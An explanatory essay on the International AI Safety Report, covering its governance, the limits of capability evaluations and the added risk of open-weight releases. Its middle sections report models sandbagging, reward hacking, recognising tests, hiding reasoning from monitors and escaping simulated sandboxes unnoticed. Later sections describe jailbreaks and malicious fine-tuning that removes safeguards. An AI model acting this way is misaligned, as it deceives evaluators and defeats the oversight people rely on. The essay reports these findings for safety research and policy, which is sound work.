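# The International AI Safety Report on capability evaluations and open-weight models

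## What is the International AI Safety Report, and whose judgement does it express?

The International AI Safety Report is a series of scientific reviews of general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as writing text, producing images and programming. Its Chair is Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a Turing Award winner. He and a group of independent writers summarise published research on what these systems can do, what risks they pose and how to manage them. The series grew out of the AI Safety Summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Two of its closely related subjects are how well tests reveal what a model can do and what risk a developer adds by letting anyone download a model.

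### Mandate and editions

*'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), a short UK government statement from the last day of the summit, sets out the mandate. The Report was to summarise the best existing research, not produce new material, and to identify where more research was needed. It was to make no policy or regulatory recommendations. Britain commissioned Bengio and supplied a secretariat. A panel of representatives from the countries at the summit and "other partner countries" was to advise him. The statement lists 29 countries and the European Union. By the time of the interim report, New Zealand had joined, bringing the total to 30 countries, and the United Nations also had a nominee. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, joined for the 2025 report.

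In *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio names the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as the inspiration for the Report. Member governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, but no government approves the text of the Report.

Three main editions have appeared, each timed for a summit.

| Edition | Published | Contributors | Summit |
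|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report | 17 May 2024 | 75 | AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 |
| 2025 report | 29 January 2025 | 96 | AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 |
| 2026 report | 3 February 2026 | over 100 | AI Impact Summit, India, February 2026 |

Two shorter Key Updates came out between the full editions because the field moves too quickly for a single yearly publication, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues explained in the first, *International AI Safety Report* (2025). That update, published in October 2025, covers new capabilities and what they imply for several risks. The second, published a month later (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), covers safeguards and risk management.

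### How a text comes about

More than 30 people wrote the 2026 report, under Bengio, two lead writers (Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl) and three chapter leads. Their listed affiliations are mostly with universities, research institutes and non-profit groups, and none is with a company that develops leading AI models. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), outside specialists read early drafts. The team then sends a consolidated draft to the Expert Advisory Panel (the nominees of governments and international organisations), a group of senior advisers, and reviewers from industry and civil society. The writers and the Chair consider the comments and incorporate them "where appropriate".

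That last phrase leaves the decision to the writers. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), which set the rules of procedure for the interim and 2025 reports, made this explicit. As Chair, Bengio had the final say on the scope, who joined the writing group, and the content, including its wording. The panel was to meet at least twice for each report. If its members could not agree, the Chair and the secretariat were to seek consensus, and if that failed the Chair decided. A member who still disagreed with the near-final version could ask for a footnote or an appendix, and the interim report has a page headed "Differing views". For the 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues state both that the writing team "jointly had full discretion" and that the Chair has ultimate responsibility.

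A finding in the Report expresses the judgement of a few dozen researchers and, where they or their reviewers could not settle a point, of Bengio. It does not express the position of 30 governments. According to the 2026 report, the panel "provided technical feedback only", and neither the panel nor the Report endorses any particular policy or regulatory approach. A disclaimer adds that the text does not necessarily represent the views of the Chair, any individual writer or adviser, or the governments that supported the work. The launch press release, PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), describes the report as "backed by" a panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and organisations, which a hurried reader could mistake for government approval.

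The writers have real independence, but the UK government overstated it in *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) when it wrote that there was no industry or government influence over the content. Governments and companies had no vote on the wording, but government nominees and companies commented on the drafts, and the writers used some of their comments. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed both full editions, and OpenAI joined them for the second. All five sell or release models of the kind the report covers. Zhipu.ai, a Chinese developer, reviewed the 2025 report. The 2026 report lists no Chinese developer among its industry reviewers, although its writers describe Chinese companies as particularly important providers of downloadable models. Chinese academics take part as panel members and senior advisers. The secretariat sits partly in the UK AI Security Institute,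 a government body, and the Crown owns the copyright.

### The American seat

The interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), and *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) both list Saif M. Khan of the US Department of Commerce as the American member of the panel. In July 2025, with the next edition in preparation, the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* list of panel members still included an American, Abby Warren, a lawyer at the same department. Both Key Updates that autumn gave the number of countries as 30. The list in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) has 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN, but not the United States. The report also gives the number of nominating nations as 29. Its recurring phrase "over 30 countries and international organisations" is therefore correct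 only if one counts the three organisations.

According to Bengio, the United States gave feedback on earlier versions but declined to sign the final one. The Commerce Department did not respond to a request for comment at the time. It is unclear whether American officials objected to something in the text or were pulling back from international commitments in general.

The effect on the report's content is probably small, because no panel member ever had a veto and researchers from Stanford, Princeton, MIT and Berkeley stayed on as writers and advisers. The loss is political, because the United States, home to many of the leading developers, is no longer among the countries that nominated someone to check the draft.

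### What the writers leave out

The ban on recommendations has formally held since Bletchley. In the 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues write that they make no "specific policy recommendations", and most sections end with evidence gaps and "challenges for policymakers". Some passages come close to recommending policy. In the pages on downloadable models, they write that "developers of open-weight models should not release models without evaluating risks" if catastrophic harm is to be avoided. This is advice, but it is addressed to companies, and they do not ask any government to enforce it. They also do not say whether a state should restrict such releases.

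The scope has also narrowed. The 2025 report had chapters on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. The 2026 report concentrates on "emerging risks", which it defines as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and leaves most of the broader concerns to others, including the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Bengio, who chairs the safety report, is also one of that panel's co-chairs, with the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel has 40 members, according to the United Nations' *Panel Members* page, and released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026.

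The 2026 report draws on evidence published before December 2025, so by the end of 2026 even its newest sources are about a year old. Important results can also appear between writing and publication, as happened with the previous edition. Its writers finished work on 5 December 2024. Before it came out in January, OpenAI shared early results from a model named o3, which did far better than any earlier model on several of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and science. Bengio added a note at the front asking readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the risk assessments were written. He also pointed out that there was not yet any public information on how o3 performed in real-world use.

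His note is a small example of what the Report calls the evidence dilemma. AI systems change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. A government that acts early on thin evidence may entrench a rule that does not work or does harm, but if it waits for firm evidence, the harm it wanted to prevent may already have occurred. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) says the UN panel has described the same problem, that firm evidence may arrive only after the chance to use it has passed. The Report's stated aim is only to ease the dilemma, by setting out what researchers know and marking the gaps.

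### Weights, and the ways to release a model

The dilemma is sharp when a developer decides whether to publish a model's weights, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards. A general-purpose AI model is a neural network, a program made of many simple units connected in layers. The weights are the numbers that record the strengths of those connections, and they determine how the model turns an input into an output. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts these numbers to improve the outputs. Anyone with a copy of the weights and computers powerful enough to run the model can use it without the developer's help or knowledge.

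An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and users can reach the model only through a service that the developer or a host runs. In the 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues describe several steps between full secrecy and full openness, adapting a scheme by the Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani. The examples come from the report and date from 2025 or earlier.

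| Level of access | What users can do |
|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing directly; the developer keeps the model to itself, as Google did with Flamingo |
| Hosted access | Use the model through one particular application or interface, as with Midjourney v7 |
| Access through an API (a channel by which other software can call the model) | Send requests from their own programs, as with Anthropic's Claude 4 |
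| API access to fine-tuning | Also adapt the model to their needs, on the provider's service, as with OpenAI's GPT-5 |
| Open-weight | Download the weights and run the model on their own computers, as with Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1 |
| Weights, data and code with use restrictions | Download the training code and data as well, under a licence that limits some uses, as with BigScience's BLOOM |
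| Fully open | Download, use, modify and share all of it without restrictions on use |

People usually call the first four levels closed. The step from the fourth to the fifth matters most for safety, and it involves more than fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on new examples. A hospital might fine-tune a model to improve its medical notes, or a small language community might do so to make it fluent in their language. The same technique can undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. When a customer fine-tunes a closed model, the work runs on the provider's machines, so the provider can monitor the use and change or withdraw the service, but it can't observe someone who fine-tunes downloaded weights. Marginal risk is the danger this adds compared with what existing models and other technologies already make possible.

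"Open source" is a stricter term than "open-weight", although many people use the two interchangeably. The 2026 report's glossary defines an open source model as one whose essential components, such as weights, source code, training data and documentation, are public under terms that let anyone use, study, modify and share the model for any purpose. Specialists still disagree about which components a developer must release and which restrictions are acceptable. Meta's Llama models fall short because their licence is restrictive and Meta publishes the code for running them but not the code for training them. Outsiders can examine an open-weight model far more freely than a closed one, but if the training data is not public, they cannot easily tell whether it included a test's questions, which would inflate the model's score.

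### Capability evaluations

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. Many are benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks on which researchers score different models. Humanity's Last Exam, for instance, contains over 2,500 very hard questions that experts wrote in more than 100 subjects. In an uplift study, researchers give some people access to a model and others only a baseline, such as ordinary internet access, and compare how well the two groups do the same task.

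Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model has skills such as aiding cyberattacks or weapons development, and developers already base decisions on them. Bengio and colleagues report in the second Key Update that in 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each put stronger safeguards on new models because pre-release tests could not rule out that the models might help someone create biological weapons. The 2026 report discusses this kind of uncertainty throughout, and uses the term "evaluation gap" for the failure of pre-deployment results to reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the real world.

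## How reliable does the Report find capability evaluations?

Every edition of the Report treats capability evaluations as good evidence that a model has a capability but poor evidence that it lacks one. The Report has expressed growing doubt about evaluations since 2024, mainly because models now more often behave differently when they are being tested.

### From "spot checks" to a harder problem

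In the interim report of May 2024, Bengio calls the usual tests "spot checks", in which evaluators try a model on a limited number of inputs and check its outputs. These tests can reveal weaknesses and harmful capabilities, but they give no quantitative guarantee of safety. They can also overestimate or underestimate a model's capabilities, because the model may behave differently with other users, in other circumstances or after someone has adjusted its components.

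The chapter on methods describes several ways that evaluation results can mislead. A score is too high if the model has memorised the answers from its training data. It is too low if evaluators prompt the model badly or do not connect it to software that a real user would add. Some benchmarks contain wrong answers or have too few questions for statistically reliable results. Comparisons with people can also mislead. The "human performance" figure for ImageNet, a well-known set of labelled pictures, came from a single graduate student. Bengio distinguishes between internal validity (whether a test gives a sound and repeatable measurement) and external validity (whether the result carries over to the real world). The "evaluation gap" described in the 2026 report is largely a failure of external validity.

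This judgement changed little in the 2025 report. Bengio writes there that estimating capabilities reliably is technically challenging and that all methods for assessing risks have limitations.

The 2026 Report is more pessimistic about capability evaluations than its predecessor. Bengio and colleagues list among the main developments of the previous year that reliable pre-deployment testing "has become harder to conduct", because models more often distinguish tests from real use and more often exploit loopholes in tests. More testing can catch a danger that a spot check missed by chance, but more tests of the same kind do not help if a model behaves differently whenever someone tests it.

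The evaluation gap affects measures of both usefulness and danger. Scores often overstate how useful a model is, but may understate its dangerous skills. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which an AI agent wrote working code that still needed lengthy repairs before a real project could use it. In another, experienced programmers took 19% longer on complex tasks with AI, although they believed it had made them faster. The models in these studies are now old, but newer ones can show the same mismatch between scores and practical usefulness. By adding scaffolding (software that gives a model tools and organises its work), outside groups have reportedly drawn greater hacking ability from some models than pre-deployment tests had found.

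### Tests that do not measure what they claim

The 2026 report groups the weaknesses of evaluations into three kinds. The first is that many benchmarks do not measure the capability they are named for. For example, a model can often answer multiple-choice questions correctly by a shortcut, such as ruling out implausible options, so its score exaggerates its skill. Outsiders often cannot check for this, because the data and procedures behind many benchmarks are not public. Other benchmarks stop being informative because most models score near the top. Bengio and colleagues also point out that to measure a dangerous skill directly, an evaluator might have to prompt the model to do the dangerous thing.

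A score can also be too low because of sandbagging, in which a model performs worse in an evaluation than it can elsewhere. In several experiments, models scored lower than usual after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions on their deployment. The term need not imply a motive. Bengio and colleagues define such capabilities by a system's observable outputs and their effects, and make no assumption about whether the system is conscious.

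These experiments show that models can sandbag, but not that they do so unprompted. By the end of 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models, had seen models sandbag when researchers prompted them to. It had no evidence that models tried to sandbag spontaneously, according to *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a summary by the law firm CMS.

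Scores can also be too high because of reward hacking, in which a model finds a shortcut that earns a good score without doing the intended task. AISI has caught models cheating in its evaluations, and it treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds because the monitor that looks for cheating may miss some cases. An evaluator who sees only the final score may therefore not know whether it is too high or too low.

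### Scores that do not predict behaviour in use

The second limitation is that benchmark scores may not reflect how a model behaves in use, which would remain true even if every benchmark measured its skill perfectly. In the 2026 report's clearest example, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025, *Training Language Models to Be Warm and Empathetic...*) fine-tuned language models to sound warmer. According to the report, the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories, agreeing with false beliefs and giving unsafe medical advice. A model that had erred on 10% of prompts would then err on 20% to 40%. Yet the warm models scored about as well on benchmarks as their more reliable counterparts, so a buyer who compared only the scores would not have noticed the difference.

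Bengio and colleagues infer from this that some harms surface only during deployment. The study shows only that the standard benchmarks missed the errors. The researchers found them by looking for them, and a developer could have done the same before release.

The second example is medical and comes from Bhimani and colleagues (2025), *Real-World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare*. According to Bengio and colleagues, models with strong benchmark results still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses across "more than 300,000 real interactions". The 2026 report does not give the share of responses that were unsafe, so a reader cannot tell whether the fault is rare or common. Almost any system would produce some bad answers in that many interactions. Elsewhere, Bengio and colleagues do give a rate from a different study, in which models gave potentially harmful answers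 to 19% of the medical questions put to them.

Both examples concern ordinary use. Some critics object more broadly that technical tests leave out the social setting in which a system does harm.

### Failures that nobody thought to test for

The third limitation is that evaluators cannot anticipate every way a general-purpose model might fail, because people use it for so many things. Researchers have found that simple rewordings of a harmful request, or translations of it into a language that is uncommon in the training data, can get past a model's safety training. An evaluator who tried only the usual English wording would miss these failures.

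A model's capabilities can also change after it is tested. Many recent models do better when they have more computing power for each answer, so Bengio and colleagues warn that their effective capabilities can improve after initial development. Users add tools, and anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can retrain it, so a result for the original version may not hold for the altered one.

Bengio and colleagues say it is difficult to prove with high confidence that a system cannot do something dangerous, because performance depends so heavily on the examples and prompts used. A single success shows that a model can do a dangerous task, but a model that has failed a hundred times might still succeed with a different prompt, a better tool or a longer run.

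### When a model recognises the test

The Report defines situational awareness as a model's ability to use information about itself or its circumstances, including the fact that someone is testing it. Models now regularly identify evaluation prompts as tests, according to Bengio and colleagues.

A finding of "no danger" is only as good as the test's chance of revealing a danger that exists. As an invented example, suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model has some dangerous skill, and uses a test that would reveal the skill nine times out of ten and never raises a false alarm. A clean result lowers the chance that the model has the skill to about 2%. If the model often recognises the test and then performs below its ability, so that the test would reveal the skill only half the time, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 11%. In practice, the evaluator does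 not know how often the test would work, and running more tests does not solve the problem if the model recognises all of them.

However, a model may recognise that it is being tested and still answer as well as it can, rather than sandbag. Recognition probably undermines tests of how a model tends to behave more than tests of what it can do, since in the latter evaluators can at least try to elicit its best performance. If a model does demonstrate a capability, the fact that it recognised the test does not weaken that result.

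Evaluators have begun to design tests that detect and reduce such behaviour. Bengio and colleagues report that these early efforts reduce it but do not eliminate it. Training that penalises the behaviour can also make matters worse by leading a model to produce outputs that evade monitoring.

### What AISI found in December 2026

Much of the evidence that models recognise tests comes from their chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers. For example, the 2026 report quotes passages in which OpenAI's o3 wrote that its prompt might be part of a test. Evaluators who rely on this text need it to accurately reflect how the model reaches its answers, and AISI has since found that it is becoming a less dependable record.

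AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is functioning as intended. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tracked the properties that monitorability depends on, using AISI's pre-deployment tests. They found that many were weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

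According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning text when told to, although they still had difficulty sustaining this over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions and has no figure for how often models do it in ordinary use.

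In another experiment, researchers told models to break out of simulated sandboxes, which are isolated environments that limit what a model can reach. The monitor had access to the models' actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The 45% figure excludes the 64% of rounds in which the model refused, and AISI was testing a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor detected nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. 凤凰网科技 adds that AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse on its own.

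AISI also found that models sometimes behave differently when they are monitored, according to 凤凰网科技. Testers therefore learn less about how such models behave unmonitored.

OpenAI, in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), expects the decline to continue. As proxies for monitorability, its researchers studied how well a model reasons without writing anything down and how far it can control what its reasoning text contains. The first ability improves as the underlying model gets better at predicting text, and the second can increase with reinforcement learning (training by reward) and with training on text that other models wrote. The researchers call both measures imperfect. AISI houses part of the Report's secretariat, so its agreement with the Report is not wholly independent, but OpenAI has no obvious interest in saying that its own models will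 be harder to oversee.

### Biological risk as a worked example

Research on whether AI helps people make biological weapons illustrates these weaknesses. In May 2024 the few existing studies had mixed results, and Bengio found no clear evidence that models gave malicious users more help than the internet did. But the evidence was thin. Nobody had yet tested whether a model helped people with practical laboratory work, and researchers had not settled how much extra help would count as dangerous.

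By January 2025, a model in new experiments had sometimes written better plans for producing biological weapons than human experts with internet access. One company raised its assessment of its best model's biological risk from "low" to "medium". Bengio noted that real attempts would still need substantial further resources and expertise, and that much of the relevant research is classified.

The evidence in the 2026 report is stronger but still uneven. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. Earlier uplift studies had found little or no effect, but their samples were small and their participants possibly unrepresentative. A newer study found that models without the relevant safeguards helped substantially more with proxy tasks than internet access alone did. Proxy tasks, such as growing low-risk bacteria, are harmless stand-ins for the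 real work. Researchers use them because a realistic study could break national security laws or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether evaluations in this field overestimate or underestimate the risk.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind strengthened their safeguards in 2025 without proof that their models were dangerous. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent and a version of GPT-5 as highly capable in this field, and called this a precaution in the absence of "definitive evidence". Anthropic's tests did not show that Claude Opus 4 had reached the company's threshold, but Anthropic could not rule out that further tests would. In effect, the companies added protections because they could not exclude the danger. This is sensible because the tests are better at finding a skill than at showing its absence.

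A better test came in February 2026, the same month as the 2026 report. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) describes a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks.

This result is compatible with o3's high score in virology, because a model may know how to fix a protocol while a beginner who follows its advice still lacks the practical skill to carry it out. The trial is good evidence that the benchmarks overstated what novices could do with the models of that time. But it was too small to rule out a modest effect, and it did not cover trained biologists or the much stronger models released since. It also does not show that the developers were wrong in 2025, because they had to act on the evidence they had.

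| Kind of test | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | That a model answers a set of questions as well as specialists do | That a person could use those answers to complete the work |
| Red-teaming (a deliberate search for faults) | That a particular fault or way round a safeguard exists | That there are no others |
| Uplift study with proxy tasks | How much a model helped these participants with a harmless substitute | How much it would help in a real attempt |
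| Randomised trial in a laboratory | Whether a model made a measurable difference to practical work | That there is no small effect, or none for other people and later models |
| Study of a released model | What happens when people actually use it | Anything before release |

### The case for evaluations

Evaluations are still needed despite these problems. Bengio and colleagues point out that companies and governments already base major release decisions partly on them. Without evaluations, they would have less information to decide with. A positive finding is usually reliable, because if a model carries out a dangerous task in a test, there is little doubt that it can. Researchers also discovered sandbagging, loopholes and test awareness through evaluations.

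Red-teaming addresses some of the complaints about benchmarks because a red team (a group that attacks a system to find its faults) can adapt to the system, follow up a suspicious answer and look for the worst case. Repeated red-teaming can also show a trend. AISI had studied more than 30 leading systems by the end of 2025. The time its red-teamers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way round a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. The government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes this as a roughly 40-fold improvement. Every system tested remained vulnerable to some form of bypass, so the work measured progress but did not show that any model was safe.

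Red-teaming also has weaknesses. In 2024 Bengio observed that developers did most of it on their own models, and that ordinary users were the first to find ways round the safeguards of chatbots that had already been red-teamed. By 2026 some researchers doubted whether it gave reproducible results. According to Bengio and colleagues, a red team's findings depend on its members, their instructions, the number of rounds of attack and the tools the model can use. A team with little time or access may find nothing wrong with a model that has serious faults. The developer must then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and no established mechanism allows anyone else to check that decision before release.

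## What does the Report conclude about the added risk of releasing weights?

In the 2026 report's section on open-weight models, Bengio and colleagues find that openness has real benefits but makes misuse harder to prevent. They give no overall estimate of the added risk. For models too weak to be dangerous, they think the benefits may outweigh the added risk, depending on how much risk the decision-makers will tolerate.

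### How the subject entered the Report

The interim report of May 2024 has no separate section on open-weight models. In its chapter on testing methods, Bengio describes closed weights as an obstacle to research, because outsiders who cannot see a model's parameters find it hard to attack, interpret or fine-tune it. He mentions a compromise called structured access, in which auditors study the full model in an environment designed to prevent leaks.

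In the 2025 report's section on this subject, Bengio writes that a "high-level consensus" had emerged since the interim report that people should judge the risks of openness by marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds. But he notes that most research did not evaluate the marginal risk of open models.

The available evidence differed by type of harm. Early studies on biological weapons found little added risk, but several studies of fake images showed that openly releasing image generators such as Stable Diffusion had led to a significant increase in child sexual abuse material and in intimate images made without consent.

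In the 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues call marginal risk "one approach" and no longer mention a consensus. They do not explain the change, but they give more prominence to the difficulties of using the idea.

### Benefits

Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, more than most universities, small companies or poorer countries can afford. Open weights let these groups study such models and build on them. Users can also run a model on their own machines without sending sensitive data to another company. More people can look for faults, although Bengio and colleagues caution that this does not guarantee anyone will find them.

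Some research is hardly possible without open weights. Developers of closed models regularly retire them, so other scientists cannot repeat an experiment on the same model, as Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, point out. (A foundation model is roughly what the Report calls a general-purpose model.)

In the 2025 report, Bengio expects open weights to help firms that build applications, but he is unsure how they affect competition among model developers. A large company that releases weights can adopt other people's improvements for free and recruit engineers who already know its technology.

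### What is different about the risks

Safeguards are much easier to remove from an open-weight model than from a closed one, because users can fine-tune the model or delete the code that blocks harmful requests. Bengio and colleagues think many users lack the skill or motive to do this, and worry mainly about highly motivated attackers. A licence that forbids misuse may deter people who fear being sued, but it does not physically prevent misuse.

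The developer also can't monitor how people use the released weights. Attackers can therefore take as long as they like to search an open model for weaknesses, then try what they find on similar closed models.

Finally, a release is irreversible. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete a model, which hinders casual users, but a determined person can get a copy elsewhere. Bengio notes that even Llama 3.1 405B, one of the most capable open-weight models of 2024, fits on a USB stick. When a developer finds a fault in an open-weight model, it can publish a corrected version, but it cannot make even honest users install it.

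### Marginal risk, step by step

The Report took the idea of marginal risk from researchers who include some of its own writers. According to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, Bommasani, Kapoor and others had already recommended it in a policy brief. In February 2024 Kapoor and colleagues turned it into a six-step procedure, adapted from how computer security specialists analyse threats, and tried it on two kinds of misuse.

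| Step | Automated search for software flaws | Faked sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Name the threat, the people behind it and their resources | Hackers, from individuals to states, look for flaws to exploit | Individuals and online groups alter pictures of acquaintances or public figures |
| 2. Describe the risk without open models | Attackers have long used automated tools | People already used photo-editing and face-swapping software |
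| 3. Describe the existing defences | Defenders run similar tools, repair flaws and pay people who report them | Platforms can take images down, but the software is everywhere |
| 4. Look for evidence that open models add risk | The researchers knew of no successful malicious use | Open models had produced vast numbers of images and had harmed identifiable victims |
| 5. Ask how easily society can defend itself against the addition | Fairly easily, since defenders can use the models too | With difficulty, since the models run on a phone or laptop |
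| 6. State the assumptions and uncertainties | Defenders will keep better access to the best tools and will invest in them | New laws may not work where people share images anonymously |
| Result | Low marginal risk | Considerable marginal risk |

Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They concluded that none of the six was enough on its own to show an added risk, but not that the studies were wrong. They thought much of the disagreement about open models arose because researchers had analysed different steps under different assumptions.

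Such a result can go out of date. The low figure for software flaws depends on the assumption that attackers will not gain much from better models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) reports that in April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen since it began testing. An analyst who repeated the six steps for an open model of that strength could not simply reuse the answer from 2024.

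Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure covers only threats somebody has already thought of, and that it does not compare the added risk with the benefits of a release. A developer therefore cannot use it alone to decide whether to go ahead.

### The choice of baseline

Marginal risk depends on what the release is compared with. Suppose a developer wants to release the weights of a model that gives good advice on laboratory work. The release may add a lot of risk compared with an internet search, but almost none if an equally good open-weight model is already available. If the only alternative is a closed model, the added risk depends on how well its provider keeps out people with bad intentions.

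Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed models are safe, since users have bypassed their safeguards too. Closed weights can also leak or be stolen. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft, but they doubt that AI data centres could withstand the most capable attackers.

A developer deciding whether to release a model's weights has good reason to compare the model with open models already available, because the developer cannot undo their release. But those models are the wrong baseline for a government that wants to know the total danger from open models, because the comparison leaves out the danger that earlier releases added.

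### How small additions add up

Bengio and colleagues have two reservations about marginal risk. It is hard to estimate, because the effect of a release depends on what other people later do with the model, and small additions can accumulate into a large total even if each one looks acceptable.

For example, suppose the yearly risk of some catastrophe is 1%, and a regulator allows any release that adds no more than 0.25 percentage points. Ten developers each release a model that adds 0.2 points. All ten models pass, because the regulator compares each one with a world that already contains the earlier ones, but together they raise the yearly risk to 3%. If the regulator had also capped the total at 2%, it would have refused the sixth model.

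In the 2025 report, Bengio compares this to the frog that stays in slowly heating water. He argues that companies or regulators must first fix a threshold of tolerable risk and then measure added risk against it. This is the right remedy in principle, but nobody can yet measure the risk of a catastrophe to within a fifth of a percentage point. The example also makes the problem look more inevitable than it is. Two similar models may add little more risk than one, and better defences could lower the total. Bengio notes that a more resilient society could keep marginal risk low while models improve.

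### How far open models trail closed ones

The gap between open and closed models affects both the baseline and how much time defenders have. If the best open model is a year behind, defenders with access to the best closed models have about a year to fix weaknesses before anyone can exploit them with a model that has no working safeguards.

Bengio and colleagues put the gap at less than a year on prominent benchmarks and report that it narrowed during 2025. They rely on an index by the research group Epoch AI that combines 39 benchmarks. The caption to their chart of that index gives a slightly different figure of about one year.

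AISI has since measured a shorter gap of four to seven months for hacking skills. Its earlier internal tests, on open models from January to September 2025, found a gap of six to ten months. To get these figures, its researchers gave open and closed models the same tasks, found the closed model whose results matched the open model's, and counted the months between their release dates.

The first kind of test gave models 70 separate tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a website, with five attempts at each. The tasks ranged from those a technically minded beginner could solve to those requiring over ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier, in February. The second kind required models to attack a simulated company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about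 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

AISI regards the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of this kind. The simulated networks also lacked the active defenders that a well-protected company would have. The researchers did not try to maximize the open models' performance, so the true gap may be a little smaller. The figures apply only to hacking and do not show how soon an open model will match the two closed models that made large jumps in April 2026.

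Safeguards barely hindered the tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, occasionally refused a task, and the researchers asked again. At list prices, one long attack on a simulated network cost about $85 with either version of Claude Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model did not get as far.

### A test for the worst case

Users can retrain an open-weight model, so tests of the published version may not show how dangerous it could become. Developers used to report mainly how often their open models refused harmful requests, but before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers retrained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

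The researchers imagined an attacker with technical skill, good data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests until it refused almost none, which did not reduce its general abilities. They then trained it further in biology, using specialist data and teaching it to make better use of a web browser. They also trained it in hacking, using 264 practice challenges of the kind that students solve in competitions.

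On written questions about the stages of making a biological weapon, the published version scored zero because it refused to answer. The retrained version did better than human experts, who scored about 20%. An evaluator who tested only the published version would have learned nothing about the model's ability to answer them.

A model reaches OpenAI's threshold for "High" capability in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss stayed below this threshold. They argued this indirectly, without testing novices, by comparing the retrained model with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had already judged to be below the threshold. On OpenAI's own four biology tests, gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one and did worse on the other three. The two models were about equal on average across four tests from SecureBio,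 a non-profit organisation.

In hacking, the extra training made little difference. The retrained model scored below o3 on every test, and no model could complete any of the simulated networks without hints.

The comparison with other open models was less reassuring. After retraining, gpt-oss was generally the strongest of them in biology, but Wallace and colleagues probably overstated its lead because they had not retrained the other models. Another open model usually scored at or near the level of the published version of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues judged the marginal risk to be small, which contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

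The test clearly improves on counting refusals, but it gives only a lower limit for what an attacker could achieve. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they had limited training data and simple tools, and that a better-equipped attacker might get more out of the model. Most of the biology tests were harmless stand-ins for the real work, so the evaluation gap applies here too. OpenAI was also testing its own product, but its researchers gave the same warning as the Report, that a series of releases could reach a high level of danger without any one of them making a clear jump. They expected that even small open models might eventually cross the threshold.

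### Can a developer make weights safe to release?

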